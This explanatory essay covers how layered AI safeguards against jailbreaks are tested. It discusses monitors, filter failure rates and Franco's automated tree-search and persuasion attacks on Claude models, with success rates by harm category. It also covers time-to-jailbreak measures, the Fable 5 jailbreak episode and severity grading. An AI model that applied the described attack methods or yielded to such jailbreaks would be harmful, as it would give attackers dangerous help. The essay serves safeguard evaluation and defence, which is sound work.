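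OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists what surrounds a model in a typical product. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, and added three more layers:

- **A conversation monitor.** A fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model decides what kind of activity the reply would help with, and blocks high-risk replies.
- **Account enforcement.** OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set risk thresholds, and may restrict, suspend or ban them.
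- **Trusted access.** Verified defenders can use abilities that the monitor blocks for everyone else.

A test of the model alone can make such a product look weaker than it is. In OpenAI's biology tests, persistent expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail. The monitoring classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks, and the launch configuration blocked all the high-severity ones that OpenAI had verified.

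A developer can multiply the failure rates of a model and its filter to get the failure rate of the whole system only if the two fail independently. Suppose an attack gets harmful replies to 4% of requests, and a filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If the failures are independent, 0.2% of requests produce a harmful reply that reaches the attacker. But an attack that disguises the request may also disguise the reply, and if the filter misses every disguised reply, the rate stays at 4%. The developer can find the actual rate, somewhere between 0.2% and 4%, only by attacking the model and filter together.

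Extra layers also give attackers more parts to attack. Anthropic concedes that users can sometimes trick its classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the product sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test of how the product handles suspicious security questions has to include that model too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that an automated search got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests and from Fable 5 on 0.6%. The answers from Opus 4.8 probably do less harm, because it is less capable.

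The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that safeguards may also work less well outside English. According to its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both are responsible. The Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, because the two failures need different repairs.

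Account enforcement is the hardest layer to test before launch. Testers who have the developer's permission don't risk losing their accounts, so their results can't measure how much the threat of suspension slows a real attacker.

### From the tested version to the released one

Before GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found its six-hour jailbreak, and OpenAI then updated the cyber safeguards several times. OpenAI gave the institute a version to check, but a configuration problem in it prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

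OpenAI also reports that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. That is good evidence that those jailbreaks no longer worked. But replaying known jailbreaks is a static test, so nobody had independent evidence at launch that another six-hour search would fail. The institute found a new jailbreak in every round of testing GPT-5.6, which suggests that such a search would probably have succeeded.

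Robustness can also fall from one release to the next. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, using two kinds of attack on each model. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks and saw only the text of the replies. In the tree search, it tried several versions of a prompt, kept the promising ones and rewrote them for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and got no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

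| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

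The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall. An operator who tested Fable 5 and then upgraded without retesting would have had a figure that was off by about a factor of three.

The size of the rise is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally in both attacks, but success rose far more with persuasion. This is not very convincing, because the persuasion attack gets only one try, so a better writer might help it more than it helps a search that can correct its own mistakes. He argues more convincingly that a stronger attacker would not make a model look safer, yet success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

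Another change may have had the opposite effect. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker model itself picked out the apparent successes in the tree search, and the judges confirmed 94% of them, compared with 60% for Fable 5. An attacker that flags only clear successes probably misses more of the less obvious ones, which would make the Fable 5.1 figure too low. Franco considers the direction of the difference between the two models reliable but its size uncertain. He has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

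Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under tree search came from not replying to many of the prompts. Counting only the attempts that got a reply, tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because each model replied to a different set of prompts. An outside tester also can't tell whether a blank reply means the model declined or a filter stopped it.

A developer may reasonably count a blank reply to a harmful request as a successful defence, but should report blanks separately. A model that often declines may also turn away legitimate users, and the protection may disappear if the developer makes the next version more willing to answer. Fable 5's resistance to persuasion remains when the blanks are left out, so it doesn't have this weakness.

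The three models also failed on different subjects. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 gave none. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. The safest choice therefore depends on what the product is for.

A product can also change without getting a new name. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) dates the first version of Franco's report to 15 June. Anthropic put a new cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 before restoring access on 1 July. A result for "Fable 5" should therefore include the date of the test.

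Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* proposes publishing the success rate for each kind of attack at every release, and holding back a release if the rate rises by more than three percentage points on the attacks and content that matter most. The jump in the success rate of persuasion attacks from 0.42% to 7.63% would have exceeded that threshold.

### Hours of expert work

Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, measures robustness by how long his team needs to find a universal jailbreak. The table gives the times Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and the later figure for GPT-5.5.

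| What the team attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| An earlier model | About 10 minutes, with a public attack the team already knew |
| A model released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| One model, on biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| The latest models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
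| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, April 2026 | 6 hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations, consistent with the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, but also states that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

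Davies calls time a rough measure. Attackers improve along with defences, so six hours of expert work in 2026 may reflect a stronger defence than seven hours in 2025. A figure for one domain also can't represent the whole product, since the same model had a time of five hours in one domain and ten minutes in another.

When a search finds nothing, the hours spent still limit how high the success rate could be. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government, private and internal teams had attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and such searches succeed at a constant rate per hour, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. This is a much stronger result than finding nothing in six hours, but determined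 attackers could still put in 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for ten people working 40-hour weeks.

These hours also don't show how long real misuse would take. Ordinary attackers have less skill than the testers, but many of them can search at once. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. How long such attackers need is unknown.

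The time it takes to find a jailbreak is also only half of what determines a product's exposure. The other half is how long the developer takes to notice and block it. In a simple model, attackers start a new search as soon as the developer blocks the last jailbreak. If a search takes a hours and noticing and blocking take b hours, a working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

b / (a + b)

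| Time to find a jailbreak | Time to notice and block it | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 week | 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 1 week | 96% |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | 50% |
| 1,000 hours | 1 week | 14% |

If the developer takes a week to respond, a 40-fold increase in search time hardly changes the exposure. The same defence, which takes seven hours to break, reduces exposure much more when the developer responds quickly. The exposure model overestimates exposure when nobody is searching and underestimates it when several jailbreaks exist at once.

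Quick responses depend on someone telling the developer about a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks in August 2026, and most of these channels required a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the two have an interest in more outside testing, but it is easy to check whether a developer has a reporting channel.

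### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration acted because it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic stated that the order gave no details.

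Nobody disputes that the technique got past a safeguard, but people disagree about what an attacker gained from it. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the Amazon report and said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

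Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and gave Moussouris the report. Still, the comparison with other models is specific enough for others to repeat, and it is strong evidence that the vulnerabilities in the report gave attackers nothing new.

The examples in a report are weaker evidence about the technique, because they show the least a jailbreak can do, just as a successful perturbation shows the least an attacker can achieve. To show that the technique was harmless, Anthropic would have had to use it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and find that the safeguards held. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique abilities, but its account describes no such test.

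The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is another static result, because the technique was found before the classifier was trained. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Grading severity

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight, and the episode showed the need for a way to compare them. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

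- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the assessors may raise but not lower. If Anthropic's comparison with other models holds for everything the Amazon technique can do, that jailbreak would get a 0.

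In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

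Both scales grade a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, so the grade can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before that would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

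Comparing a jailbreak with the help attackers can already get from other models is the right way to decide how urgently to fix it, but a poor way to measure total risk. If three widely available models help with a dangerous task, a jailbreak that makes a fourth model help too scores zero, even though attackers can easily do the task. The score would rise if the other three developers tightened their safeguards, so the fourth developer would then need to grade the jailbreak again.

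The grades also depend on who assigns them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and benefit from understating severity. They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company. A shared scale would make the grades easier to compare, but domain experts would still have to judge how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

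### A minimum bar and a full argument

Someone also has to decide how much protection is enough. With its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, describes the standard as deliberately modest. A model that fails it is open to published techniques that other developers already block, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

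A safety case has to do much more than a minimum bar. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants and railways commonly need one. For an AI product, the argument would have to cover every row of the table at the start of this section, and a gap in any row would leave the conclusion unsupported. A minimum bar takes less work and is easier to enforce, and it is useful for catching the worst products.

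*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes something in between. It makes seven recommendations, which ask developers to:

- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless prompts;
- report how easily users can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they do;
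- judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since access tiers and platforms may differ;
- state how the safeguards will get stronger as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how new findings will change the assessment;
- give vetted researchers wider access, with more oversight in return.

Separate results for each configuration would prevent a developer from using one figure for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reporting how often harmless prompts are blocked would reveal models that look robust because they decline too much. Shared benchmarks are static tests, so a standard that uses them also needs adaptive testing.

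GovAI's report acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all three and rate a product against different kinds of attacker. Such ratings would be more useful than a single score, because a product may be safe enough against amateurs but not against a government.

### An overclaim and its repair

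The subtitle of FAR.AI's press release reads, in part, "Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once". The test doesn't support that, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, not techniques that drew harmful replies to only a few requests. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 gave 620 replies that the judges confirmed as harmful. FAR.AI is more careful in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which limits the finding to "the scope of our testing" but leaves readers to look up that scope.

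For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence supports this claim:

In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques on the released GPT-5.6 Sol. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The attackers saw only the model's replies. No combination worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any of five domains, according to an automatic judge that missed about a quarter of harmful replies in a check against human labels.

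The claim would be wrong or misleading if it left out the attacker, the access, the effort, the version or the judge. Without the detail that the combinations were fixed, it would seem to conflict with the UK institute's results. Without the date, it would appear to cover the safeguards OpenAI has introduced since. Without the judge's error rate, readers would not know that the test could have missed a working technique.
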